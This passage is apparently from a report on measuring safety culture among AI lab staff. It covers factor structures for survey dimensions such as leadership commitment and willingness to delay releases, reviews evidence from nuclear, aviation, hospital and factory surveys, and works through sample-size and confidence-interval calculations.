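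It is also possible that psychological safety is a cause of safety culture and not a part of it. INPO lists freedom to raise concerns as one of its ten traits of a healthy safety culture, but one nuclear safety culture inventory places psychological safety outside the culture. If it is outside, leadership, deference and delay should be closely related to one another and less so to psychological safety. The same pattern would appear if psychological safety were a part of the culture that is only loosely related to the rest, so a single survey could show that it is distinct from the other factors without showing that it is a cause.

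The wording of the items suggests a fifth structure, with one factor for the lab and one for the team. The leadership and delay items are about the lab as a whole, while the psychological safety and deference items are about the respondent's team. Zohar and Luria found a correlation of only .41 between scores for top management and for supervisors, which suggests that staff judge the two levels fairly separately. Some employees told Mills they fear that executives will put profits before safety, but such employees may still think highly of their own teams. To check whether the level or the subject matter separates the items, a lab could add a few that cover the same subject at the other level, such as one about raising a concern with an executive.

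### Does culture cause the answers, or do the parts make up the culture?

In all five structures, factors cause the answers, which methodologists call reflective measurement. If an employee comes to think better of the lab's leaders, she should rate all the leadership items more highly, which is why the items correlate. The items are partly interchangeable, so dropping one loses some precision but leaves the meaning of the factor much the same.

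In formative measurement, the parts make up the whole. A household's wealth, for example, consists of its savings, its property and its pension. Wealth does not cause any of them, and households with more savings need not have larger pensions. A formative index of safety culture would be

index = a × leadership + b × psychological safety + c × deference + d × delay,

where a, b, c and d are weights that say how much each part counts.

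Factor analysis cannot test this equation, because a formative index implies no particular correlations among its parts to compare with the data. The four parts could correlate .8, 0 or −.3, and the index would be equally valid. The weights have to come from a judgement about what matters, perhaps by the lab's board, or from data on outcomes such as near misses, rather than from correlations among the parts.

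In a reflective scale, an item that correlates weakly with the rest is a poor measure of the factor, and dropping it usually improves the scale. In a formative index, such an item may be the only measure of an essential part of the construct. If a lab dropped its delay items because they correlated weakly with the others, the remaining scale might fit very well without measuring whether the lab ever waits.

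Researchers do not always keep formative and reflective models apart. Vogus and Sutcliffe write that collective mindfulness, the quality their scale is meant to measure, "consists of" five processes, which sounds formative. They then test whether the nine items reflect one underlying factor. The good fit shows that nurses' answers to those items tend to go together, but not that mindfulness causes the processes.

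One way to decide whether the four dimensions are ingredients of safety culture or effects of it is to imagine changing one of them. If a lab's board banned releasing models with unfinished tests, willingness to delay could rise within weeks, but people would have no obvious reason to admit more mistakes. This suggests the dimensions are at least partly ingredients. On the other hand, a deep assumption shared across the lab, such as that a mistake could be irreversible, might raise all four. The most reasonable starting point is probably a mixed approach that treats the items within each dimension as reflective and leaves open how the dimensions combine. The model with four correlated factors suits this well because it does not require a single cause behind them.

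### Predictions for the 20-item survey

The table gives the item correlations that each structure predicts for the full survey, with five items per dimension. Every item loads .7 on its factor, so any two items that share a factor correlate .7 × .7 = .49. The factor correlations are invented for illustration. They are .5 in the four-factor structure and in the one that places psychological safety outside culture, .7 between leadership and each dimension it drives, and .4 between the lab and team factors.

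| Pair of items | One factor | Four correlated factors | Leadership drives the rest | Psychological safety outside culture | Lab and team factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dimension | .49 | .49 | .49 | .49 | .49 |
| Leadership and psychological safety | .49 | .25 | .34 | .25 | .20 |
| Leadership and deference | .49 | .25 | .34 | .49 | .20 |
| Leadership and delay | .49 | .25 | .34 | .49 | .49 |
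| Psychological safety and deference | .49 | .25 | .24 | .25 | .49 |
| Psychological safety and delay | .49 | .25 | .24 | .25 | .20 |
| Deference and delay | .49 | .25 | .24 | .49 | .20 |
| *Evidence against it* | Items correlate more highly within dimensions than between them | Two factors correlate close to 1 | Other dimensions correlate more or less than leadership explains | Psychological safety is as close to the other dimensions as they are to each other | Leadership and delay separate, or psychological safety and deference do |

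Of the 190 correlations in a 20-item survey, 40 are between items from the same dimension, and each of the six pairs of dimensions accounts for 25. Before fitting any model, an analyst can average the correlations in each group and compare the averages with the table. The table's values are invented, so the comparison should focus on which groups have higher averages than others. Chance could easily hide the smaller differences in a small sample. For example, if leadership drives the other three dimensions, its items correlate .34 with items from those dimensions, while items from any two of those dimensions correlate .24 with each other.

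The other structures are restricted versions of the model with four freely correlated factors. That model can therefore reproduce every column, so a good fit for it is not evidence against leadership as the driver. It also has more parameters to estimate, which matters when comparing the models. The analyst can test the restrictions by imposing them and checking whether the fit gets noticeably worse.

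A lab should also write down which result it expects. It could reasonably predict that leadership commitment and willingness to delay will have the highest correlation, because senior leaders usually decide when a model is released, and in the factories the items about schedules did not separate from those about management's commitment. The lowest correlation will probably be between psychological safety and willingness to delay, because employees judge the first by how their colleagues treat them and the second by company decisions that many of them never see.

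## What factor analyses found in nuclear power, aviation and hospitals

Researchers have tested structures like these in factories, nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals for more than forty years. The answers usually match the planned dimensions roughly. But some dimensions often correlate so highly that they are hard to tell apart, and a second group of respondents often produces a different set. The nuclear industry has the most detailed record, including a survey whose developers published how well successive versions fit the data.

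### The British nuclear inventory

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees safety at Great Britain's nuclear sites, commissioned University of Manchester researchers to build an industry-wide survey, the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI). *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory*, by Siegl, Clarke and colleagues, describes how they reviewed earlier models and interviewed ten experts. They arrived at six dimensions: leadership, immersion (how valued and engaged people feel), accountability, challenge, reporting and compliance. After 15 more interviews they wrote items, then asked 14 employees and contractors to think aloud while answering a draft. Participants kept saying that their answers would depend on which leaders the question meant, so the team wrote separate items for senior leaders and line managers. The resulting survey had 90 items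 in 20 sub-dimensions.

In the first test, 952 people at eight of the 17 organisations licensed to run nuclear sites answered the survey. The report gives no fit values for the model with all 20 sub-dimensions, only an undefined "NC". This probably means the software did not converge on a solution, which can happen when factors overlap too much to separate. Siegl and colleagues do report high cross-loadings, meaning some items depended on a dimension other than their own. They merged several sub-dimensions and cut 22 items. The revised model, with 68 items, 17 sub-dimensions and seven dimensions, fitted the same 952 sets of answers well.

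The second survey, in April 2023, was a fairer test, because the team had settled on the model before seeing the new answers. It drew 3,480 responses from 15 of the 17 organisations. The table shows how well the model fit. TLI values near 1 are good, as with the CFI, and SRMR values near 0 are good, as with the RMSEA.

| NISCI model | Respondents | Items | CFI | TLI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
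| First survey, 20 sub-dimensions | 952 | 90 | NC | – | – | – |
| First survey, 7 dimensions | 952 | 68 | .94 | .93 | .05 | .05 |
| Second survey, 7 dimensions | 3,480 | 68 | .90 | .89 | .07 | .06 |
| Second survey, 6 dimensions | 3,480 | 60 | .92 | .92 | .06 | .05 |

Siegl and colleagues counted fit as acceptable if the CFI and TLI were at least .90 and the RMSEA and SRMR were below .06. By that standard, the seven-dimension model passed on the CFI, narrowly missed on the TLI and SRMR, and missed on the RMSEA. They describe the fit as good and the seven dimensions as confirmed, but "borderline" seems a better description. Fit may have dropped between the two surveys because the second had a wider sample. It included operating reactors, which are not among the sites listed for the first, and a model tuned to one part of an industry tends to fit less well elsewhere.

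In a further revision, the team merged compliance into reporting, reworked some other sub-dimensions and dropped eight more items. This produced the current inventory, with six dimensions, 15 sub-dimensions and 60 items.

### Was the final model confirmed?

The published accounts do not report a test of the six-dimension model on new data. Its fit values come from the same 3,480 people whose answers prompted the revision. *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023), written by the ONR inspector who commissioned the research, says the team made "several minor modifications" after the second survey, but these removed a whole dimension and eight items, which seems more than minor.

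The rise in the CFI from .90 to .92 is also weak evidence that six dimensions are better than seven. Dropping the items that fit worst nearly always improves the fit to the same answers, even if those items fit badly partly by chance. The team could have avoided this problem by randomly splitting the 3,480 people into two halves, revising the model on one half and testing it on the other. The two CFI values also describe different sets of data, because 68 items have 2,278 correlations to reproduce and 60 items have 1,770.

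Shaw wrote that the Manchester team planned a much larger data collection in 2024 and that a journal article would follow. ONR now offers the inventory free to nuclear organisations, and its page for users refers them to the original research report. ONR does not let users download the answers because it wants to protect respondents' anonymity, so an organisation cannot check the six dimensions on its own staff's data.

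The research report also gives no fit for a one-factor model. The full statistics are in a technical appendix to the user manual, and the report's evidence that the dimensions are separate is mostly correlations from the first survey. Correlations between dimensions ranged from .33 to .85, and correlations within dimensions from .49 to .90. Siegl and colleagues conclude that the dimensions are distinct because the first range is lower. But the ranges overlap from .49 to .85, so at least one pair from different dimensions correlated more strongly than a pair from the same dimension.

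Inspectors' ratings provide some evidence from outside the survey that the six dimensions give separate information. ONR asked 67 of its inspectors to rate the safety performance of the 15 organisations. Organisations with high ratings scored higher than those with low ratings on all six dimensions, which a single overall opinion of safety would also produce. Organisations with high and medium ratings differed significantly only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting, which suggests that these three dimensions are more informative among the better organisations. However, a significant difference on three dimensions and none on the others does not show that the differences are larger on those three. The researchers would have to test that directly, and 15 organisations is a small sample for such a test.

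### Two levels of leader, and psychological safety on both sides of the line

The inventory's split between senior leaders and line managers held up better than most of its other distinctions. Siegl and colleagues also gave respondents the general safety climate scale that Beus and colleagues published in 2019. Scores on that scale correlated between .78 and .84 with the line management sub-dimensions, but only between .54 and .58 with the senior leadership ones. When people are asked about safety at work in general, they seem to think first of their own manager. These results fit the modest correlation that Zohar and Luria found between factory workers' views of top management and of their supervisors, and they make the structure with one factor for the lab and one for the team more plausible.

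People who think well of their line managers do not always think well of senior leaders, which is the evidence for two factors. Workers also rated line managers higher on average, at 4.12 against 3.77 on a five-point scale. That difference is useful to an organisation, but it is not evidence of two factors, because averages do not affect correlations.

Siegl and colleagues treat psychological safety as an antecedent, a condition that helps to produce safety culture without being part of it. They measured it with Edmondson's scale and found that it correlated with every dimension of the inventory, most strongly with line management. But the inventory's reporting dimension has a sub-dimension called "feeling safe", which covers raising concerns without fear of personal consequences. One of its items, "People who raise safety issues are seen as troublemakers", is close to what Edmondson asks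 about teams. The regulator's own guidance, ONR's *A Practical Guide for Enhancing Safety Culture* (2026), also describes "feeling valued", part of the immersion dimension, as a practical manifestation of psychological safety.

The inventory's diagram therefore puts psychological safety outside the culture, although some of its culture questions cover it. A joint factor analysis of Edmondson's items and the inventory's could show whether nuclear workers distinguish the two, but the report gives only correlations between scores. An AI lab could easily run this analysis if it put its psychological safety items in the same survey as its other safety culture items.

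The inventory has no dimension for deference to expertise or for willingness to delay. Delay is missing partly because of the survey method. Siegl and colleagues point out that people find it hard to judge how others make decisions, so the inventory covers leaders' visible behaviour instead. For example, one item is about whether senior leaders prioritise safety as highly as they say they do. Under this approach, a lab's record of postponing releases would count as evidence about its leaders.

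### Nine factors at American reactors

Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, 97 percent of those in operation. Morrow and Barnes worked at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and Koves worked at INPO, the industry body. They randomly chose about 100 people at each site from staff lists. Of the 6,333 people they invited, 48 percent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers.

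The first version had 110 items, drawn from INPO's principles, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), NRC inspections and published surveys. Morrow and colleagues randomly split the sample into halves. On the first half they ran a principal components analysis, a close relative of factor analysis that does not separate an item's unique part from what it shares with other items. They kept nine components, which together accounted for 58 percent of the variance, and called them factors. They then removed 50 items that were repetitive, that many people could not answer, or that correlated weakly with the rest. The nine factors were:

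- management commitment to safety (20 items)
- safety communication (7)
- willingness to raise concerns (6)
- supervisor responsibility for safety (6)
- questioning attitude (6)
- decision-making (5)
- prioritising safety (4)
- personal responsibility for safety (3)
- training quality (3)

A confirmatory factor analysis of the other half, about 1,438 people, gave an RMSEA of .05 and a CFI of .88. Morrow and colleagues call this adequate, although the CFI is below the .90 that the British team used. They also note that every item loaded significantly, but in a sample this large even a loading of about .06 would usually be significant. Their design still has an important advantage over the British one, because they tested the final 60 items on people whose answers had not produced the nine factors. Both halves came from the same sites in the same summer, so the test shows that the structure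 was not a fluke of one random half, but not that it would hold in another industry or another year.

The article does not report a one-factor model, nor how much of the 58 percent belonged to the first factor. A rough lower limit follows from another number in the article. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of reliability that depends on the number of items and the average correlation between them, was .98 for the 60 items together. If the items have similar variances,

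alpha = 60r ÷ (1 + 59r),

where r is the average correlation between two items. An alpha of .98 gives an r of about .45. The first principal component of the 60 items must then account for at least (1 + 59 × .45) ÷ 60, or about 46 percent, of their variance. Because the alpha is rounded, this limit could be anywhere from 40 to 53 percent. It would be lower for the original 110 items, since the researchers removed some for correlating weakly with the others.

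The answers therefore had much in common. Either a single general opinion of the plant or nine separate but highly correlated factors could explain this.

### High correlations between sites

Morrow and colleagues also report correlations between the nine factor scores. The significance levels in their table fit a sample of 63, so the correlations are evidently between site averages, not individual answers. Averaging over about 46 people per site removes much of the noise in individual answers, which tends to raise correlations, but these are very high even so. The table gives the correlations for the four factors closest to what an AI lab might ask about.

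| | Management commitment | Raising concerns | Decision-making | Prioritising safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management commitment | – | .81 | .93 | .86 |
| Raising concerns | .81 | – | .85 | .79 |
| Decision-making | .93 | .85 | – | .89 |
| Prioritising safety | .86 | .79 | .89 | – |

The parts of the survey closest to willingness to delay are decision-making, whose example item is about taking a conservative approach to nuclear safety, and prioritising safety, whose example item is about putting safety ahead of production goals. Both correlate more highly with management commitment than with willingness to raise concerns. This agrees with the prediction that, at a lab, willingness to delay will be most strongly related to leadership commitment and least to psychological safety. But the differences are small, and 63 sites are too few to estimate them precisely.

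Personal responsibility for safety was the most distinct factor, with correlations between .26 and .48 with the other factors, but also the least useful. Nearly everyone strongly agreed with items such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", so the factor averaged 6.54 on a seven-point scale. Morrow and colleagues suspect that people answer more favourably about their own attitudes than about their colleagues or employer, and they doubt the factor's value as an indicator of safety culture. The British inventory shows a similar pattern. Its highest score, 4.40 out of 5, is for challenge, which includes items such as "If something seems unsafe, I stop and question why". A lab that asked its engineers whether they personally take safety seriously could easily get a separate factor that is a poor measure of the lab's safety culture.

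The factors sometimes related differently to what happened at the sites. Questioning attitude correlated more strongly than the overall score with allegations, which are safety concerns that people report to the NRC. Its correlations were −.41 in the year of the survey and −.48 in the next, compared with −.21 and −.36 for the overall score. But other differences did not last. Training quality correlated −.46 with unplanned reactor shutdowns in the first year and only −.09 in the second. The researchers calculated 220 correlations of this kind, so some would look strong by chance alone.

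High correlations between factors also make it hard to tell which factor matters. When Morrow and colleagues used all nine factors to predict allegations, the coefficients for prioritising safety were +.48 in the first year and +.53 in the second. Taken literally, these coefficients mean that sites that prioritised safety more received more allegations when the other eight factors were equal. On its own, prioritising safety had a weak relationship in the opposite direction (−.09 and −.21). When predictors overlap this much, the model estimates each coefficient from the small part of the factor that the others do not share, so the coefficients can be erratic. A lab with four highly correlated scores would have the same trouble working out which one best predicts near misses.

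### Did nuclear workers learn the structure?

When Koves and Barnes presented the survey to an NRC committee, its chairman, Bley, raised an objection that applies to most safety culture research. Nearly all of the respondents had probably seen INPO's principles for a strong nuclear safety culture, the source of many of the items. If workers were taught that a questioning attitude and conservative decision-making are separate virtues, their answers may partly reflect that training.

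Koves agreed that most respondents had seen the principles, but he doubted that they had memorised the sixty or so detailed attributes under them. Barnes added that the survey also used items from other industries and NRC material that plant workers did not know. Given these replies, respondents were probably not matching items to a remembered list, but a shared vocabulary could still affect how people group their impressions. Koves also told the committee that he and his colleagues chose the nine factors because they were "the most interpretable", so the researchers' own familiarity with the principles may have influenced the choice.

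If the objection is right, surveys of AI lab staff should produce less distinct factors. The industry has no shared list of safety culture traits for staff to learn, and a new employee may never have heard of deference to expertise. People who haven't learned to distinguish the traits may answer from a general feeling about the company, which would raise the correlations between factors.

### Aviation: ten traits without a factor analysis

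After the Boeing 737 Max crashes, Congress required the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to assess the safety culture of its aviation safety staff every year until 2031. Worthington, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Development and Implementation of a Safety Culture Survey*, describe the survey it developed to do so. They adopted the IAEA's Harmonized Safety Culture Model, which has ten traits:

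- individual responsibility
- questioning attitude
- communication
- leader responsibility
- decision-making
- respectful work environment
- continuous learning
- problem identification and resolution
- environment for raising concerns
- work planning

Worthington and colleagues call this a priori measurement, meaning that they chose the traits before writing the survey. Four researchers then looked for items in published surveys designed for or used by governance organisations. The report's contents page lists checks of content validity (whether the items cover the traits) and face validity (whether they look sensible), along with results on who responded and how usable people found the survey, but no factor analysis. On that evidence, the ten traits are a good way to organise the survey's items, but it remains open whether FAA staff distinguish all ten.

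The American reactor survey partly supports the list. Six of its nine factors closely match one of the ten traits: management commitment, raising concerns, decision-making, questioning attitude, communication and personal responsibility. It produced no separate factor for a respectful work environment, problem resolution, work planning or continuous learning, although training quality overlaps with continuous learning. Siegl and colleagues are more sceptical, and say that earlier measures built on the IAEA's model had problems with validity and reliability, partly because traits such as decision-making and learning apply to individuals, groups and leaders at once.

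Shaw's reasons for doubt include a 2013 test by de Castro and colleagues of an older IAEA model with five dimensions. A single dimension fitted the answers of workers at a Spanish nuclear plant better than the five did. Neither the British nor the American report directly compares one factor with several. However, the test covered only one plant, and the IAEA has since replaced the model.

The FAA's survey also lets an organisation save time by giving each respondent a random selection of the items for each trait. This helps response rates, and the missing answers don't bias the results because chance decides which questions people miss. But it leaves fewer answers for each correlation. If everyone answers a random half of the items, only about a quarter of respondents will answer any given pair, so a lab with 400 respondents would have about 100 people's answers for each correlation.

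Airlines provide a clearer case of a planned factor structure that failed. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, researchers gave a safety culture survey to the pilots and managers of a large US airline and had to revise their model because of the results. The new version had four factors: organisational commitment, operations interactions, and the formal and informal safety systems. In 2008 another team used the revised survey in the flight operations department of a major European airline and concluded that its safety culture was positive and effective. High scores, however, don't show how many factors the survey measures.

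One positive result from aviation comes from a survey of 5,176 operational staff and 1,230 managers in air traffic management across 17 European countries, which found good psychometric properties for a safety culture model designed for that industry. Jobs, training and equipment in air traffic control are unusually similar everywhere, which probably helps a factor structure carry over from one country to another. AI labs may have less in common with one another.

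### Hospitals

Hospital researchers have mostly translated an existing American survey and checked whether its factor structure still holds. Besides the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture, they often use the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which has six scales: teamwork climate, safety climate, job satisfaction, stress recognition, perceptions of management and working conditions.

In a Chinese test of the questionnaire with 1,689 respondents, the whole model fitted acceptably but some subscales fitted poorly. This can happen because a fit index for a whole survey summarises all of its correlations, and one subscale accounts for few of them. In the 20-item lab survey, for example, the five delay items produce only 10 of the 190 correlations, so the whole model could fit well even if those items were only weakly correlated with one another. A lab would therefore need to check the fit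 of each dimension separately.

Researchers who tested the Croatian version found a general factor that accounted for 42 percent of the common variance, which is the variance that items share. The other 58 percent belonged to specific groups of items. This result does not fully support either side of the debate, because an overall score would capture something common to every item but miss more than half of the variance the items share.

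A safety culture survey adapted for Dutch primary care did not keep its original structure. In Swiss home care, some dimensions correlated so highly that they nearly merged, as the factors for management support and organisational learning did in the Norwegian nursing homes. These settings differ from hospitals in ways that could matter. A general practice might have only a handful of staff, so a question about hospital management does not clearly apply there, and a home care nurse spends most of the day away from her colleagues. An AI lab that borrowed hospital items would be using them in a setting even less like a hospital than these two.

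*Advancing Measurement of Patient Safety Culture* (Ginsburg, Gilin and colleagues, 2009), a Canadian study, used a stronger design than most translations. It surveyed staff at 10 health care organisations in 2005 and again in 2006, with 11,586 respondents in all. The researchers explored the factors in the 2005 answers and tested them on the 2006 answers. A structure that passes this test is less likely to reflect chance in one sample or the staff and events of one year. An AI lab that surveys its staff every year could do the same with little extra work if it keeps the items the same.

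### Climate scales that did not repeat

The longest record of factor analyses comes from factories and building sites, starting with Zohar's eight dimensions in 1980. Brown and Holmes tested his model on American production workers in 1986, found that it did not fit, and ended up with three factors: how much management cares about workers' well-being, how actively it responds to that concern, and how much physical risk workers see in their jobs. Dedobbeleer and Béland tried the three-factor model on construction workers in 1991 and preferred their own two-factor model.

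The number of factors fell from eight to three to two in just over a decade. Differences in the questionnaires and statistical methods may explain some of this decline, since a short survey cannot produce many factors. Workers in different industries may also see safety differently. A builder who moves from site to site may have less to say about a company's safety committee than a factory worker who sees its members every day.

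Coyle and colleagues (1995) gave the same questionnaire to two similar Australian service organisations and found seven factors in one and three in the other. Differences in the items cannot explain that gap. Part of it may be an artefact, because factor analysis is subject to chance and judgement, particularly when researchers decide how many factors to keep. But the result is a serious reason to doubt that the dimensions of a survey developed at one AI lab will hold at another.

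Flin and colleagues (2000) compared 18 safety climate scales and sorted their dimensions into themes. Nearly three-quarters of the scales covered management, about two-thirds covered the safety system and risk, and about a third covered themes such as work pressure and competence. This shows that researchers tend to ask about similar things, but not that workers' answers divide in the same way.

Guldenmund was more critical in his 2007 review of safety culture questionnaires. He argued that the factors seem to express little more than an overall evaluation of management, and that researchers often mix questions about the organisation, the work group and the individual. The British nuclear results support both points to some extent. The dimensions correlate highly, and answers differ clearly depending on the level of leader a question refers to. But the inventory also includes items on accountability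 and reporting that measure more than opinions of a boss, and these were among the dimensions that separated highly rated organisations from average ones.

### What a lab should expect

These studies suggest that a lab's four dimensions will be highly correlated, probably above .5 and in some cases above .8, which would make the structure hard to see in the raw data. If every item again loads .7, and leadership commitment and willingness to delay correlate .85 (the top of the range in the British survey), a leadership item and a delay item would correlate .42, close to the .49 between two leadership items.

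Leadership commitment and willingness to delay are probably the most likely pair to merge into one factor, given the results from the factories and the American reactors. Even if they do, the lab should keep the delay items. Staff may give similar answers about leaders and launch dates because no launch has yet forced leaders to choose between safety and the schedule. After a year in which leaders funded safety research generously but refused to move a release date, the two sets of answers could diverge.

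The clearest separation may well be between items about the whole lab and items about the respondent's own team. The illustrative psychological safety items are about the team and the delay items are about the lab, so an analyst who saw only those two groups of items might think that staff distinguish speaking up from waiting, when they are really distinguishing their immediate colleagues from the executives.

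The dimensions may also differ between labs and change within a lab as it grows. A company with 300 employees, where most people know the chief executive, could show one factor for leadership, and two once it has several layers of managers. A structure found at one lab is therefore best treated as a hypothesis at another. Before the survey, a lab could write down which dimensions it would merge and how highly they would have to correlate. If it changes the model after seeing the answers, it should also report the fit of the original model and wait for the next year's survey before calling the new one confirmed.

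## How much a few hundred respondents per lab can show

A lab that sets a correlation threshold for merging two dimensions also needs enough respondents to tell whether the correlation meets it. The big labs employ thousands of people, but a survey may reach only a few hundred, and some of the most interesting groups of staff are smaller than that.

### Why no single minimum works

Textbooks disagree about the minimum sample size for factor analysis. *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999) lists recommendations of at least 100, 200 and 250 respondents, and ratios of three to ten respondents per item. Other rules are based on the number of parameters the model estimates. A model with four correlated factors and 20 items has 46 parameters (20 loadings, 20 unique variances and 6 factor correlations). Newsom's course handout *Summary of Minimum Sample Size Recommendations*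 (2023) lists rules of five and ten respondents per parameter. Depending on the rule, the 20-item lab survey would need anywhere from 60 to 460 respondents.

MacCallum and colleagues argue that these rules wrongly assume that one minimum sample size suits every study. The factor model treats the unique parts of different items as uncorrelated. That may be true of the whole staff, but in any sample the unique parts will correlate a little by chance. For example, the employees who misread one item may happen to be those who were having a bad week when they answered another. With 100 respondents these chance correlations are typically about .10, and with 400 about .05.

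Chance correlations between the unique parts of items distort the results more when those parts are large. If two items each load .8, their true correlation is .64, and a chance correlation of .10 between their unique parts shifts the observed correlation by .6 × .6 × .10, or about .04. If both items load .5, the true correlation is only .25 and the shift is about .075. So a survey with strongly loading items can use far fewer respondents.

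MacCallum and colleagues checked this reasoning on 3,600 simulated samples of 60, 100, 200 or 400 people. Sample size made little difference when the factors explained 60 to 80 percent of each item's variance, but a great deal when they explained 20 to 40 percent, especially if the survey had many factors. With 20 such items and 100 respondents, 97 percent of the samples gave a usable solution for three factors, but only 16 percent did for seven. In the other samples, the calculation either never settled on an answer or gave an impossible one, such as a negative variance. The table gives the rough guidelines they drew from the results.

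| Variance that the factors explain in each item | Factors and items | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 percent | Well-measured factors | Can be well below 100 |
| About 50 percent | Few factors, well measured | 100 to 200 |
| Mostly under 50 percent | Few factors, six or seven items each | Well over 100 |
| Mostly under 50 percent | Few factors, three or four items each | At least 300 |
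| Mostly under 50 percent | Many weakly measured factors | Well over 500 |

If the lab's items loaded at .7, the factors would explain 49 percent of the items' variance, and 200 respondents might be enough to recover four factors with five items each. If the loadings were .55, the factors would explain only 30 percent, and 300 respondents would be safer. Even these numbers are probably optimistic for a safety culture survey. In the simulations, the factors were uncorrelated, the model was exactly true, and MacCallum and colleagues already knew the number of factors. But nuclear workers' answers produced highly correlated factors, and a lab wants to find out how many factors there are.

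Wolf, Harrington and colleagues (2013) also ran simulations in *Sample Size Requirements for Structural Equation Models*, and their models needed between 30 and 460 respondents. Two later studies used these results to justify their own sample sizes. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* reports that one factor with loadings of .50 needs 190 respondents with three or four items, but 90 with six or eight. *The Virtual Client Experience Survey for Mental Health and Addictions* reports that five factors with about four items each and loadings near .8 need 120.

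Simulated data are tidier than real answers, so Christiansen, Mejía-Rodríguez and Strietholt (2026) used answers from international school surveys in 65 countries for *Field Trial Sample Size for Scales (FiTS3)*. They took 70 scales, each meant to measure a single factor, and drew 500 random samples of each size from 25 to 500 people. They compared the fit indices in each sample with those for the country's full data. The RMSEA was off by .034 on average with 100 respondents, .023 with 200 and .015 with 500. In a lab with 200 respondents, a rise of .02, like the one between the two British nuclear surveys, could easily be chance.

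Christiansen and colleagues prefer at least 200 respondents, accept 100 to 200 when people are hard to recruit, and advise against fewer than 100. They studied one factor at a time, so their advice covers whether items fit a single dimension, but not the harder task of telling two related dimensions apart.

Five-point answers further increase the number of respondents needed. They are ordered categories rather than true measurements, so analysts often use estimation methods designed for such data. Newsom recommends 200 to 500 respondents for these methods and notes that with fewer than 200, the standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of the estimates, can be seriously wrong.

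### A worked example with 200 respondents

An analysis can run without trouble and still leave the factor correlation uncertain. Suppose 200 employees answer five items on leadership commitment and five on willingness to delay, and the lab averages each set into a score. Each score has a reliability of .80, so 80 percent of its variance comes from the factor and the rest is noise. Five items loading about .67 each would give this reliability. The two scores correlate .68.

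Noise in the scores weakens their correlation, so the analyst corrects for it by dividing by the square root of the product of the reliabilities:

factor correlation = .68 ÷ √(.80 × .80) = .85.

The standard error of a correlation r among n people is roughly

(1 − r²) ÷ √n = (1 − .68²) ÷ √200 = .038.

A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so the interval for the correlation between scores runs from about .61 to .75. Dividing both ends by .80 gives an interval of about .76 to .94 for the factor correlation.

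This interval excludes 1, so the lab can reject the idea that its staff see no difference between leadership and delay. But it includes both .80 and .90, so if the lab had decided in advance to merge dimensions that correlate .90 or more, 200 respondents would not be enough to tell whether to merge these two. Narrowing the interval to .80 to .90 would take nearly 700 respondents, because halving its width takes four times as many people.

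A few hundred respondents are enough to answer easier questions. If leadership commitment and psychological safety had a factor correlation of .50, the same calculation would give an interval of .35 to .65. The lab could then be confident that leadership commitment is more strongly correlated with delay than with psychological safety.

The arithmetic is approximate because it treats the reliabilities as known, although the lab would estimate them from the same answers, and because it makes the interval symmetrical, which is not quite right for a correlation near 1. A confirmatory factor analysis estimates everything together and would give a slightly narrower interval here.

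The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of items and respondents, keeping the factor correlation at .85 and the items equally good. Although a correlation can't exceed 1, an upper end above 1 means that the answers are compatible with a single factor.

| Items per dimension | 100 respondents | 200 respondents | 400 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | .62 to 1.08 | .69 to 1.01 | .73 to .97 |
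| 5 | .72 to .98 | .76 to .94 | .78 to .92 |
| 10 | .76 to .94 | .78 to .92 | .80 to .90 |

Doubling the items from five to ten helps about as much as doubling the respondents. With two items per dimension, even 200 respondents are too few to rule out a single factor. In *The effects of sampling error and model characteristics*, Anderson simulated samples of 50 to 300 people. Estimates were generally right on average, but the estimated relations between factors were biased when each factor had only two items.

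### When teammates answer alike

The example assumes that the 200 answers are independent. But people on the same team have the same manager and hear the same news, so the second person to answer partly repeats the first. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this as the share of the variance in answers that lies between teams and not within them. The design effect turns it into a loss of information:

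design effect = 1 + (team size − 1) × ICC.

For teams of 8 and an assumed ICC of .15, the design effect is 1 + 7 × .15 = 2.05, so the 200 respondents give about as much information as 98 independent ones. This widens the interval for the factor correlation from .76–.94 to .72–.98, which only just excludes 1.

This approximation is probably pessimistic, because the formula is for average scores. A correlation is an average of products of scores, and two teammates' products are less alike than their answers. If the answers are roughly normally distributed and the dimensions are related in the same way within teams as between them, the formula should use roughly the square of the ICC. The design effect is then about 1.2, and the interval is about .75 to .95.

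Neither condition is safe to assume, because answers often bunch at the favourable end of the scale and Edmondson's two separate factors were closely related across teams. The real loss is probably between the two estimates.

The loss grows quickly with the number of respondents per team. If the 200 people came from eight whole departments of 25, the same ICC would give a design effect of 4.6, and their answers would estimate an average score about as precisely as 43 independent ones. A lab would estimate overall correlations better by inviting a few people from each of many teams, but it would then learn little about individual teams, which its managers may care about most.

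### Safety staff as a subgroup

A lab may also want to know whether its safety staff distinguish the dimensions in the same way as its other employees. When the labs declined to say how many safety staff they have, a Bloomberg Opinion columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to estimate the numbers. According to the column, which Mint published in 2026, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and identified 373 people working full time on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, and the other three labs averaged about 85 each.

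OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that the estimates were too low, but none offered its own. Anthropic added that safety was not "siloed into one function". According to the column, the search probably missed some people, but Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. The true number could well be several times higher, depending on who is counted.

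If all 119 people at Anthropic answered, the interval in the example would be about .73 to .97, without adjusting for teams. If 48 percent answered, as in the American reactor survey, there would be 57 responses and an interval of .68 to 1.02. The lab could not then tell whether its safety staff see one dimension or two. At a lab with 85 safety staff, the same response rate would give about 41 responses, far below the 100 that Christiansen and colleagues treat as the minimum.

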